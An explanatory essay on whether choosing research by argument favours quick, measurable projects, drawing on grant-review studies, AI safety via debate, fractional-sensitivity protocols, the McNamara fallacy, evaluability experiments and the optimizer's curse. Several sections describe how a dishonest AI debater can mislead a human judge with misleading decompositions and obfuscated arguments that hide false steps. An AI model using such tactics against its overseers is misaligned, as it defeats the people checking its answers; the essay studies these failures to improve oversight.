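# Does judging research by argument favour quick, measurable results?

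## What it means to choose research by argument

In argument-based evaluation, a judge or panel chooses between research directions by which case is most persuasive, before results exist. Governments, charities, universities and companies fund most research this way. Critics suspect that this favours work with early, measurable results, even when slower or more speculative work has better prospects. Defenders reply that work that can be checked soon deserves some preference.

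Suppose a funder has money for one of two projects on solid electrolytes, materials that replace the liquid in a battery and carry ions (charged atoms) between its two ends. One team promises to raise the ionic conductivity of a known material by a fifth within a year. The other wants to develop a theory of how ions move through solids, which chemists only partly understand. If the theory succeeds, it might guide the design of every solid electrolyte in about fifteen years.

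The funder can't wait to see which project turns out better, because the panel that chose will have disbanded by the time the theory has proved useful or useless. The funder will also never learn what the rejected project would have achieved, because nobody will run it. A funder who always picked the one-year project would build up a respectable record of modest successes without finding out what it had missed. Past projects offer some guidance, but somebody still has to argue about which of them resemble the current proposals.

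### Who does the judging

Real panels face similar choices. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, compare two researchers who study AI-driven news systems. One works on a language with few speakers and has no dataset, no agreed measure of success and no partner in the news business, so she or he might spend the first year putting these in place. The other works on English and already has data, measures and preliminary results. A panel could reasonably call the English project more feasible. But Trattner and LaRosa point out that if panels keep choosing projects for their readiness, the smaller language will stay neglected because it was neglected before.

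In companies the judge is a research director or a board, with shareholders waiting for returns. Increasingly, the judge is an AI system. In September 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had cut half the applications to a British cybersecurity call before any person read them. After a backlash, CRANE, which ran the call, promised to reassess all of them, Times Higher Education reported in *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). The European Research Council had restricted reviewers' use of AI that March in *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026). Its reviewers may use AI to polish their prose, but not to summarise a proposal they have not fully read or to assess its merit, even on their own computers.

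*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) compares AI judges with human ones, using six openly available models to score 2,267 British grant applications. The best model agreed with individual reviewers at a rank correlation of 0.19, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation. The reviewers agreed with one another at only 0.24. The gap was much wider with members of the final panels, at 0.14 against 0.38. These were small models by the standards of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence of what the strongest systems could do. A more important limitation is that Yusuf compared the models with human opinion of the proposals, not with what the projects went on to discover, so a model could match the reviewers perfectly and still reproduce whatever bias they have.

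### The debate game

AI researchers have their own reason to care about judging by argument. If AI systems come to know more than the people who check their work, those people will need a way to tell good answers from bad ones. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for this. Two AI systems see a question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, and training rewards each system for winning.

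Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. They continue until one of them sees no reply that would change the judge's mind. The judge doesn't have to consider every fact about Alaska and Bali, because each debater has a motive to attack the other's weakest point. The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They present this as something to test in each setting.

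Part of their optimism comes from the theory of computation. Their model replaces the human judge with a fast checking procedure H, which takes a question q and returns yes or no. If one system supplies an answer x for H to check, the procedure can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x)". These make up the class NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to verify once found. If an opponent can then reply with any objection y, the question becomes whether there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) returns yes. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow in step with some fixed power of the question's length, debate reaches the class PSPACE, which covers every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go is one such problem. The theorem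 assumes debaters who never miss the best move, so Irving and colleagues treat it as an analogy rather than a forecast.

They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Then two debaters who could see the whole image chose the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and one for a false digit fixed in advance. Neither could fake a pixel. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

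### Why research strategy is a harder question

Debaters can't reveal any fact today that settles whether a theory of ion transport will matter in fifteen years. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin toss, where debating whether the coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever shows it. Some facts relevant to a research decision do exist today, so debaters can contest the team's record, the soundness of its mathematics, or how often similar theories have proved useful. But most of the decision lies in weighing all this together, and debate follows a single line of argument. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise the whole body of evidence and let the other attack any part of the summary. This works when considerations simply add up, but they are not sure it works otherwise.

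Chance makes the problem worse. Irving and colleagues warn that when a process has random steps, a dishonest debater can choose the outcome of each one so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely improbable. A debater could do this with a story about the distant payoff of research: the theory works out, experimenters confirm it, a chemist uses it to design a material, a factory learns to make the material, and carmakers buy it. If each of those five steps has a 60% chance given the ones before, the whole story has about an 8% chance. Argument can therefore oversell long-term research as well as undersell it.

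It may be that nobody knows the answer. In the debate game, the judge can reward a debater who shows that the question is too hard to settle, although debate becomes useless if this argument always wins. A funder is less free to leave the question open because it still has to allocate the money.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have nonetheless considered using debate-trained systems for similar decisions. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI adviser that helps developers brainstorm, prioritise and design research directions. They leave out questions that involve value judgements and consider tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days. The choice between the battery projects falls outside both limits, because it covers fifteen years and depends partly on how much a benefit to people in 2041 should count. Buhl and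 colleagues also worry that people may know some truths only through intuition built up from many examples, which they could not turn into a deductive argument. An experienced researcher's sense that a problem is ready to be tackled seems to be knowledge of this sort, and it would fare badly in a debate.

Sometimes researchers don't even know the setting in which their results will matter. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes how hard it is to find concrete work to do now to address catastrophes in a future world that AI has radically transformed.

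### Some terms, and three things people run together

Research is legible when an outsider can see and check its progress, usually through a clear measure. The conductivity project is legible because another laboratory can repeat the measurement. A project's horizon is the time between starting it and learning whether it worked, which is one year for the conductivity team and fifteen years for the theorists.

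A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of solid electrolytes, where conductivity is a proxy for a good battery. A manufacturer also needs a material that stays stable where it meets the electrodes and that a factory can produce in bulk, and no single quantity that is easy to compute captures all of that.

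A long shot is a project with a low chance of success but a very large payoff, such as listening for radio signals from other civilisations. Long shots can be good bets. A 1% chance of something worth 500 times the safe alternative is worth five times as much on average, if both estimates are honest.

Conceptual research, of which philosophy is the standard example, clarifies a problem or builds theory and yields few measurements along the way. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith contrasts conceptual research with ordinary empirical science and with tasks where success means making a number go up. Conceptual work lacks the feedback those provide, so evaluators have to rely on "just thinking about it". Carlsmith thinks humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement in conceptual fields than in the other two. Conceptual research therefore depends on argument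 both to win funding and, years later, to establish whether the money was well spent.

Being measurable, producing results soon and being easy to defend aloud are separate properties of research, though people who complain about short-term research tend to treat them as one. A trial that counts deaths among people taking a drug against ageing has a very clear measure but might take thirty years. A philosopher can clear up a confusion in a few months without producing anything that can be counted. A researcher can defend the search for life on other planets to a stranger in one sentence, however long the search might take. A zoologist who proposes to count the mites on gulls' feet can promise firm numbers by spring but may struggle to explain why anyone should fund the work.

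Different institutions favour different properties of research. Earnings targets reward speed, metrics in university assessment reward what an assessor can count, and spoken debate rewards what a listener can follow. These biases so need different remedies. If a panel rejects theory because it cannot follow the argument, letting it award longer grants won't help.

### The McNamara fallacy

Critics of measurement often cite the McNamara fallacy, named after Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968. The American opinion researcher Daniel Yankelovich coined the phrase in 1971 as a warning to marketing executives. Today in Science History's *Daniel Yankelovich Quotes* traces the passage to the magazine *Sales Management* of 15 November 1971, though later writers often give 1972. Yankelovich described four steps. People first measure whatever is easy to measure, which is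 fine as far as it goes. They then disregard the rest, or give it an arbitrary number. Next they presume that what they can't easily measure isn't very important, which Yankelovich called blindness. Finally they say that it doesn't exist, which he called suicide.

The example comes from the Vietnam War. The historian Edwin Moïse writes in *The War in Numbers* that the Americans would probably have relied on statistics even without McNamara, because a guerrilla war offers few captured cities by which to track progress. They hoped to kill enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them, so they counted bodies. Headquarters pressed units for high counts, and officers who reported low ones risked their chances of promotion. In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general, sent a questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had commanded in Vietnam, and 64% completed it. Jones (2026)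 reports that 61% of those who answered said the counts were "often inflated", and 55% thought the kill ratio was a misleading guide to progress.

The strategy built on the body counts may have been a bigger mistake than the false numbers that usually get the blame. Moïse argues that invented bodies were roughly offset by real deaths that no American could count, from bombing, shelling and disease. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, puts the error in the overall estimates at no more than 15 or 20 percent and blames the strategy instead. Even from a perfect count of the dead, the generals could not have worked out how many more soldiers North Vietnam was willing to send.

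A smaller episode in Moïse's account is closer to the case of research. In 1964 American advisers began to rate South Vietnam's coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched each month. The patrols moved to crowded fishing grounds, where they could search many boats quickly, and away from waters where they were more likely to meet the enemy. Even if every search was real and every monthly total correct, rating the patrols this way led them to the wrong place.

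Bisht and colleagues make the same charge about science done with AI. They argue that AI tools need numerical targets and plenty of data, so researchers who use them drift towards problems that have both. They cite Hao and colleagues' analysis of 41.3 million papers, which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers while the range of topics under study shrank by 4.63%. This is some evidence of drift, but it does not establish that the lost topics were worth more than the ones that replaced them.

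To compare evaluators with McNamara is to accuse them of concluding that something does not matter because they cannot measure it. This is a stronger claim than that measures are imperfect, which everyone accepts. A panel that takes the theory of ion transport seriously, judges its prospects to be poor and funds the conductivity project has not committed this fallacy, and may have made a sensible choice. To show that a panel has committed it, a critic must show that the panel marked the theory down by more than its uncertainty warranted.

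Critics of choosing research by argument say that argument itself favours the project whose advocate can point to a number, so funders regularly pass over long-term work that deserved the money. Their opponents hold that a promise nobody can check for fifteen years should count for less, because wishful thinking lasts longest where no result can correct it. One proposed remedy is to fund some research without requiring reviewers to agree, for instance by letting a single reviewer insist on one proposal. Another keeps the debate but has the judge also consider how easily one mistake would overturn each case and whether there is a better option that neither side has proposed.

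## The case that argument favours research with early, measurable results

Critics who think that argument favours early, measurable results say that even a patient, careful judge who follows sensible rules would pick the one-year battery project over the fifteen-year theory too often. The reasons they give range from how debates end to what debaters learn to propose. Computer scientists have proved theorems relevant to one part of this case and psychologists have tested another, but much of the rest is conjecture.

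### Debates end in something the judge can check

A debate helps a judge who knows less than the debaters by narrowing their dispute to a question the judge can answer. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below a billion, which is too many for the judge to count. She must also say how many are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her figure for one of the halves is wrong too, and Bob says which. She then splits that half, he picks again, and after about 30 rounds they are arguing over whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test.

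*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) likewise describes debate as narrowing to a claim that is easy to verify. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe building this narrowing into the rules of debates they ran between people at OpenAI in 2019. Judges had ten minutes to choose between two answers to a physics puzzle, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. In free-form debates, the dishonest debater often dodged questions and drew attention away from the weak part of the argument. So the researchers made the debaters argue about one disputed claim at a time. The judge then decided the whole debate on the last round, which was about a "very narrow, specific claim".

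A debate about the battery conductivity project might come down to whether a similar additive worked in a related material last year, which the judge can look up. A debate about the battery theory can't be settled this way, because its main question is whether chemists will be using the theory in 2041.

The theory needn't lose the argument, because its critic can't show that it will fail any more than its advocate can show that it will succeed. The lack of evidence hurts the theory only if the judge puts the burden of proof on whoever makes the distant promise, which seems likely when that person is asking for money. Barnes and colleagues can't settle the matter, because they chose puzzles with one clearly right answer that the debaters understood. They had trouble even with a question about slinkies (toy springs), because videos showed what the springs do but none of the debaters could explain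 why. A choice between research projects is much less like their puzzles than the slinky question was.

### A critic needs only one missing step

The advocate of a long shot usually has to defend a chain of steps, while a critic can attack whichever step looks weakest. Irving and colleagues build this into the rules of their debate game, where a debater can win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, even if the opponent gave several. They need this rule so that one short exchange can stand in for all the arguments the two sides could have had. In competitive debating between people, by contrast, a speaker loses credit for leaving any of the other side's arguments unanswered.

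Irving and colleagues also see that the rule works badly when someone combines several pieces of weak evidence into a strong case. They suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if its advocate has overstated it. An advocate who gives a factory a 60% chance of learning to make the new material would then not lose the point to a critic who shows only that it might fail. But they note that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and they wanted experiments before trusting debates of this kind.

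There is also some evidence that critics don't have the advantage. In the trials that Barnes and colleagues ran, a dishonest debater would often break the problem down in a misleading way and then make claims that were each true. An honest debater who could only attack this account seemed to do worse than one who had built a case of their own. Long, elaborate arguments were a bigger problem, because the rules treated an argument as correct if the critic knew it contained a flaw but couldn't say where. These were informal observations about physics puzzles, but a researcher with a visionary fifty-page plan could exploit the same weakness in front of a funding panel. Whether critics or advocates have the advantage probably depends a great deal on the rules.

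### A rule against fragile arguments

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, propose rules that deal with the long argument and its hidden flaw. They do it by making some fragile arguments lose automatically. Their protocol, from October 2026, is the clearest case of a debate format that penalises sensitivity on purpose. (An argument is sensitive if an error in one or a few of its supporting claims would overturn its conclusion.)

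Alice makes a claim, splits it into sub-claims, and says which of these are true. The two sides have agreed beforehand how the sub-claims combine into a verdict. If Bob shows that Alice's split is more sensitive than the rules allow, she loses at once. If the split is within the limit, he picks a sub-claim at random, with odds set by the rules, and Alice has to defend it by splitting it in turn. After a fixed number of levels, a human judge checks the sub-claim they have reached.

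Li and colleagues give an example from social science. Alice claims that a certain statistical assumption is justified, and everyone agrees to accept this if most of the published papers are correct and support it. She says two thirds of them do. If no more than half do, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers (2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6). Bob draws one paper at random from the two thirds on her list, so his chance of drawing one she misdescribed is at least (1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4. The sensitivity of her argument is the inverse of this, 4.

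Now suppose Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim. One error would overturn her majority, so Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. Under the new rules, he can instead object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses.

The general definition, which mathematicians call fractional block sensitivity, gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more. Any set of errors that could overturn the verdict must have a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest total weight across all sub-claims that meets this condition. If Bob picks a sub-claim at random in proportion to the weights, his chance of picking an incorrect one in a false argument is at least 1/ρ.

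This makes it easy to work out the sensitivity of a chain of ten necessary steps. An error in any one step overturns the conclusion, so each step must have a weight of at least 1 on its own. With a weight of 1 each, the ten steps give a sensitivity of 10. If only one step is false, Bob has a 1 in 10 chance of picking it.

The difference grows quickly when sub-claims have sub-claims of their own. With d levels, Bob catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d, so the debaters have to run the protocol roughly ρ^d times to be nearly sure of catching it. With three levels, that is about 4³ = 64 runs for arguments like the one about the papers and 10³ = 1,000 for chains of ten steps. Three levels of ten steps also produce exactly 1,000 claims at the bottom, so debating such an argument saves no work over checking every part of it. With 99 papers at each level, there would be 970,299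 claims at the bottom, but the debaters would still need only about 64 runs. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can avoid this growth if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can use the judge's answers but not information about how the judge reaches them.

Li and colleagues do not discuss how to choose between research projects, so applying their result to that choice is an inference from their definitions. Suppose Alice claims that the theory of ion transport will guide electrolyte design by 2041, and can support this only with a ten-step argument. Under a limit of 4 she loses, even if every step is true. The conductivity team can pass by pointing out that two thirds of earlier experiments with similar additives succeeded.

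Li and colleagues say that people should be very suspicious of an argument that depends heavily on individual pieces of evidence when each piece rests on fuzzy human judgement. This rule is reasonable because errors accumulate. If a judge is right about each step 90% of the time, independently, the chance of being right about all ten steps is only 35%. But the rule is a problem for research because it does not distinguish a long argument that somebody has padded to deceive the judge from one that is long because the research itself is long.

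### Two projects and a small number

So far the advocate has been trying to show that the theory will succeed. A funder only needs to know whether the chance of success is high enough to justify the money, and for long shots the answer depends on very small probabilities.

Suppose Project A has an 80% chance of producing something worth 10 units, so its expected value is 8. Project B has a 2% chance of producing something worth 1,000, so its expected value is 20. A funder who makes many such bets and cares about the total should choose B, even if A were certain to succeed, because A would then be worth only 10. But if B's true chance is below 0.8%, its expected value falls below 8 and A is the better choice.

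Early results could do little to tell the two cases apart. Suppose a believer puts B's chance of success at 2% and a sceptic puts it at 0.7%. An encouraging first year that doubled the odds would raise their estimates to about 4% and 1.4%, without showing whose original estimate was right. Final results would not help much either. If a funder backed a hundred independent projects like B and waited for all of them to finish, the chance of seeing no successes would be 13% if each project had a 2% chance, and 45% if each had a 0.8% chance. A hundred failures would therefore favour the sceptic's estimate, but they wouldn't settle the argument.

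Yet a debater could easily move a judge's estimate by this much. Suppose B depends on ten steps, each equally likely given the steps before it. An overall chance of 2% requires a chance of about 68% for each step, and 0.8% requires about 62%. So a critic can reverse the decision by persuading the judge to lower the estimate for every step by six percentage points, or for just one step from 68% to 27%. Nobody has data that would separate 68% from 62% for a step such as "a factory will learn to make this material".

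An advocate can exploit the same weakness. If B's true chance is 0.5%, each of the ten steps has a chance of about 59%, and raising this to 62% is enough to win the money. The arithmetic shows that argument is an unreliable way to choose between A and B. It doesn't show that the errors favour A. For that, something has to make judges lean towards doubt when they hear about long chains and distant payoffs. (A judge might also have a sound statistical reason to discount an estimate as uncertain as B's.)

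B's advocate can make one sturdy argument by appealing to a record of similar projects. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 comparable projects paid off on this scale. Only 8 successes are needed to match A, so Bob would have to find errors in 13 of the 20 before the total fell below 8. By Li and colleagues' definition, the argument's sensitivity is 20/13, or about 1.5, which is lower than in their example of the published papers. A rule against sensitive arguments therefore works against a long shot only when its advocate has no defence except a story in which everything goes right. But a genuinely new theory may have no obvious set of comparable projects, and the debaters can then argue about which ones to count.

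### What people find easy to justify

Judges of research may lean towards whatever is easy to defend. *Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) proposed that people facing a difficult choice often look for reasons, or construct them, to justify it to themselves and others. AcaWiki's *Choice Based on Reasons* summarises experiments on the attraction effect, in which adding a third option that is plainly worse than one of the original two makes people more likely to choose the one that beats it. The effect was stronger among people who expected others to evaluate their decision, and people thought the favoured option was easier to justify and less likely to draw criticism. The effect would probably favour a proposal to improve conductivity over a one-of-a-kind theory, because the proposal will more often be judged alongside a weaker one of the same kind.

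A 1993 experiment by Eldar Shafir complicates this claim. Participants imagined serving on a jury that had to award custody of a child to one of two parents. One parent was average in every respect. The other had strong merits, including an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but also clear drawbacks, such as frequent travel for work and minor health problems. Some participants decided which parent should get custody, and others decided which should be denied it. If people used the same basis for both decisions, the share who awarded custody to the second parent and the share who denied it to that parent would add up to 100%. They added up to 119%. Shafir argued that people look for merits when they choose and for faults when they reject.

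FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, part of a public record of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat the experiment, one of which found a small effect in the opposite direction. Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, replied that the descriptions were out of date. For instance, people now saw average working hours as a real attraction. With updated descriptions, they got totals of 128% and 119%. Their reply is reasonable, but a finding that depends on choosing the right descriptions is an unreliable guide to other settings. If it does carry over, it could apply to a long shot, which has large merits and large faults like the second parent. A panel might then favour the long shot when asked which proposal to fund, but reject it when asked which proposals to throw out. So people can rely heavily on reasons without always favouring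 the safe choice.

Experiments on evaluability, or how easily people can tell whether a value is good or bad, match the critics' complaint more closely. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students how much they would pay a programmer to work in a language called KY. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 KY programs. The other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. Students who saw only the candidate with high grades offered more than students who saw only the other, because they knew what a grade average meant but had little idea whether 70 programs was a lot. Students who saw both candidates tended to offer more to the one with more experience.

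Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones. The preference reversed when people saw both sets together. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025) describes a replication of three studies from the same work with 403 participants. The "less is better" effect held up in all three.

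These results suggest that reviewers who score proposals one at a time will rely on whatever they can easily evaluate, such as a publication record or a promised percentage. They also support using debate, because a debate puts the options side by side, and people gave more weight to the harder-to-evaluate attribute when they compared options this way. This benefit may not extend to distant payoffs. Seeing 70 programs next to 10 helps because both numbers measure the same thing, but nobody has a comparable pair of numbers for what two lines of research will be worth in fifteen years.

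People give an attribute more weight when it appears as a number than when it appears in words or pictures, even when they see the two side by side. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments, with more than 23,000 people, that varied which attribute appeared as a number. In one, participants chose between promoting a software engineer who was more likely to advance and one who was more likely to stay with the company. The engineer more likely to advance was picked by 44.2% of participants when only the chance of advancement appeared as a percentage, by 21.8% when only the chance of staying did, and by around 30% when both appeared in the same format. Participants also had a key that translated the verbal descriptions into percentages, so the percentage gave them no extra information.

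Ease of comparison seems to be part of the reason. In another experiment, participants chose between two plans for a park, one more beneficial to the community and one more efficient. When benefit appeared as a round score such as 75/100, 84.1% chose the more beneficial plan, compared with 75.0% when efficiency had the round score. The effect disappeared when Chang and colleagues wrote the same scores as awkward fractions, such as 51/68. People who felt comfortable with numbers were more susceptible, so panels of scientists may be susceptible too.

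Hsee and other psychologists use the term lay rationalism for a broader habit of basing decisions on hard, objective attributes and playing down softer ones that also matter. The tendency to favour numbers has the best experimental support of any part of the critics' case. But Chang and colleagues studied hotels, charities, job candidates and parks, and mostly recruited their participants online. None of their experiments involved expert reviewers choosing between research proposals. The tendency to favour numbers could also help a speculative project if its advocate puts a number on the payoff. A judge who finds numbers persuasive might accept Project B's payoff of 1,000 without asking where it came from.

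### What debaters learn to propose

A judge's slight preference can keep some projects from being proposed at all. In the debate game, each side chooses what to argue for. Suppose the judge mildly prefers measurable work and picks project A over the less measurable project B in 60% of debates between them. When both debaters propose the same project, each wins half the time. If its opponent proposes A, a debater wins 50% of the time by proposing A and 40% by proposing B. If its opponent proposes B, it wins 60% of the time by proposing A and 50% by proposing B. Proposing A is better in both cases, so a debater that has learned to win will always propose it. B then becomes a neglected option, a course of action that no party has proposed, even though the judge would pick it in 40% of debates against A.

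This is conjecture when applied to research proposals. Irving and colleagues do worry that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and they expect skilled debaters to learn ways of influencing that tendency. They don't say whether debaters would weaken or strengthen it. Training debaters to win has had good effects in the one setting where researchers can check. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges gave more correct answers to questions about short stories they couldn't read themselves. Those questions have known answers, so researchers could see that the winning arguments were usually right. The choice between A and B has no known answer to check against. It also isn't obvious that debaters would settle on modest, measurable proposals, since competitive debaters have come to favour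 catastrophic scenarios.

Bisht and colleagues describe a similar narrowing in AI systems that do science, though they attribute it to the tools rather than to any judge. They argue that researchers with a powerful tool look for problems that suit it, when they should start from what a field needs and build tools for that. MatterGen, an AI system that generates candidate materials, can aim for whatever property its user specifies, but someone must first decide whether conductivity, stability or ease of manufacture is what holds batteries back. Individual scientists have little reason to resist the narrowing. The analysis of 41.3 million papers that Bisht and colleagues cite found that scientists who used AI received 4.84 times as many citations as those who did not, although this doesn't show that AI was the cause.

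Many AI scientist systems use a second model to criticise and rank the first model's ideas. Bisht and colleagues point out that this only reorders ideas the first model has already produced. They gave about a hundred papers on materials science and biology to 12 leading models from four developers and asked for new hypotheses that would extend each paper. On a similarity scale where 1 means that two texts have effectively the same meaning, hypotheses for the materials papers scored 0.64 when they came from different developers' models and 0.72 when they came from repeated answers by a single model. Asking ten models instead of one raised the effective number of distinct hypotheses out of ten from 2.9 to only 3.6. Hypotheses about the same paper are bound to overlap somewhat, and the test doesn't show that the missing ideas were long-term or hard to measure. But the results suggest that a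 funder could hold debates among several AI systems and still get much the same few proposals.

Bisht and colleagues limit their argument to the natural sciences. They exempt mathematics because a proof checker can detect a system's error within seconds, whereas an attempt to make a new material can take months and leave a result that someone must then interpret. They also think that better AI scientists could eventually help with long, risky problems, which human scientists rarely attempt because their incentives favour incremental work. They recommend making reviews of research proposals public and training such systems on them, to teach the systems which questions are worth pursuing. If the reviewers rated risky work too low, the systems would learn to do the same.

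## The case for preferring research that can be checked soon

Reviewers may be right to give a speculative project a low score. Defenders of checkable research usually accept that long-term work matters, but they argue that a promising story is very easy to write, and that a panel with no results to look at has little to judge except the quality of the story.

### Mistakes come to light when someone can look

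In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler published a paper in which a simulation error had made one set of figures wrong. Tim Nieman, a consultant, told them about it, and they printed the right figures in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). A figure they had given as 0.22 should have been 0.54. The error lasted about a year because anyone with a computer can rerun a simulation. A claim about which theories chemists will be using in 2041 could be just as wrong, but nobody will be able to show it until then.

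Estimates of future benefit also seem to err towards optimism. In *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, GiveWell, which researches charities for donors, reported serious faults in a leading set of figures on how much good aid programmes do per dollar. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) that the more he and his colleagues dug into such an estimate, the more unwarranted optimism they found.

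A funder can still choose long projects, because a long project can often be given a serious test early on. Suppose the work on the theory of ion transport has two steps, and both must succeed. One is to assemble a large set of measurements, which takes ten months and has a 90% chance of success. The other is to test whether the theory predicts the conductivity of one simple crystal, which takes a month and has a 50% chance of success. The chance that both succeed is 45% in either order. But a team that starts with the measurements will spend 10.9 months on average before it finishes or gives up (10 + 0.9 × 1), while a team that starts with the crystal will spend 6 (1 + 0.5 × 10). With any number of independent steps like these, the team spends the least time on average if it starts with the step that has the highest chance of failure per month of work.

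People tend to do the opposite and begin with the parts they know how to do. A funder could correct this by paying for the crystal test first, then deciding whether to fund the other ten months.

### Long arguments with a hidden flaw

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call the long arguments that honest debaters at OpenAI couldn't fault "obfuscated arguments". Such an argument contains a few false steps among a great many true ones, and neither debater knows which are false. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong, which a dishonest debater would also say about a sound argument.

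Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number chosen because its factors are extremely hard to find. The honest debater says that the number has smaller prime factors, runs a standard test that confirms this, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says that it has no smaller prime factors. He picks some number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which would be able to factor the number. The dishonest debater also insists that the honest proof has a mistake somewhere. A judge who spot-checks either argument will nearly always find that the step they check is correct.

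Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, because the honest debater could explain that testing whether a number is prime is far easier than factoring it. But they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics puzzles they were studying, and those were harder to tell from honest ones. To build one, a debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. He argues that the sub-claim is true and supports his answer, then repeats this with others. If his answer is wrong, many of the sub-claims will be false, and by treating them as true he can defend almost anything, without needing to know which ones are false. An optimistic researcher could presumably write a grant proposal this way without meaning to deceive anybody.

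Honest arguments can be just as unwieldy. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments about the puzzles, and each had reached about 30 steps with less than half of the argument done. To reach the right verdict, the judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure about a single step. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, honest arguments get this long because reasoning that is short for an AI system can become impossibly long when a person must be able to judge every step.

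Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for errors or robust enough to survive several of them. They also believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. They think experts can justifiably be 90% confident far more often than they can prove it to a layperson in a reasonable time. A funder who rejected every long argument would therefore reject much real knowledge.

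Experiments partly avoid this difficulty, which is one of the better reasons for wanting early checks. A prediction comes out right or wrong however the researcher arrived at it. A chemist with excellent intuition about ion transport who explains it poorly may lose a debate to a more fluent colleague and still predict a crystal's conductivity correctly. Barnes and Christiano expect that without such tests, almost any system of rewards will favour whatever "sounds plausible to human supervisors". It isn't obvious that AI judges would do better, since they tend to overrate grand ideas.

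### How much to discount an uncertain estimate

Suppose nobody is deceiving anyone and the estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. A funder who picks the project with the highest estimate should still expect disappointment, because that estimate is probably too high. Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse.

In their example there are three projects, each with a true value of zero, and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 on average. With 30 projects it will be about 2, according to a textbook calculation in Muehlhauser (2011), *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. ("True value" here means the expected value the funder would calculate with unlimited time and money, so a long shot can have a high true value and still fail.)

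The curse weakens as the projects' true values get further apart. In Smith and Winkler's corrected figures, the average disappointment falls to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation of the error apart, and the funder picks the best of the three projects 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the average disappointment is 0.07 and the funder picks the best project 98% of the time.

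The usual remedy is to adjust each estimate towards what one would expect of a similar project, and to adjust it more when the estimate is rough. GiveWell gives the example of a beer-ranking website that added ten imaginary reviews, each at the site's average score of 3.66 out of 5, to every beer's real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews would then score 3.97, and one with a hundred would score 4.88.

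For research projects, let the average true value of similar projects be μ, with standard deviation τ. Somebody estimates this project's value at x, with an error whose standard deviation is σ. If both the true values and the errors follow bell curves, Bayes' rule gives an average of μ and x in which each has a weight of one over its variance:

(μ/τ² + x/σ²) / (1/τ² + 1/σ²)

Multiplying the top and bottom by τ²σ² and rearranging gives a more convenient version:

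corrected value = prior mean + [prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)] × (estimate − prior mean)

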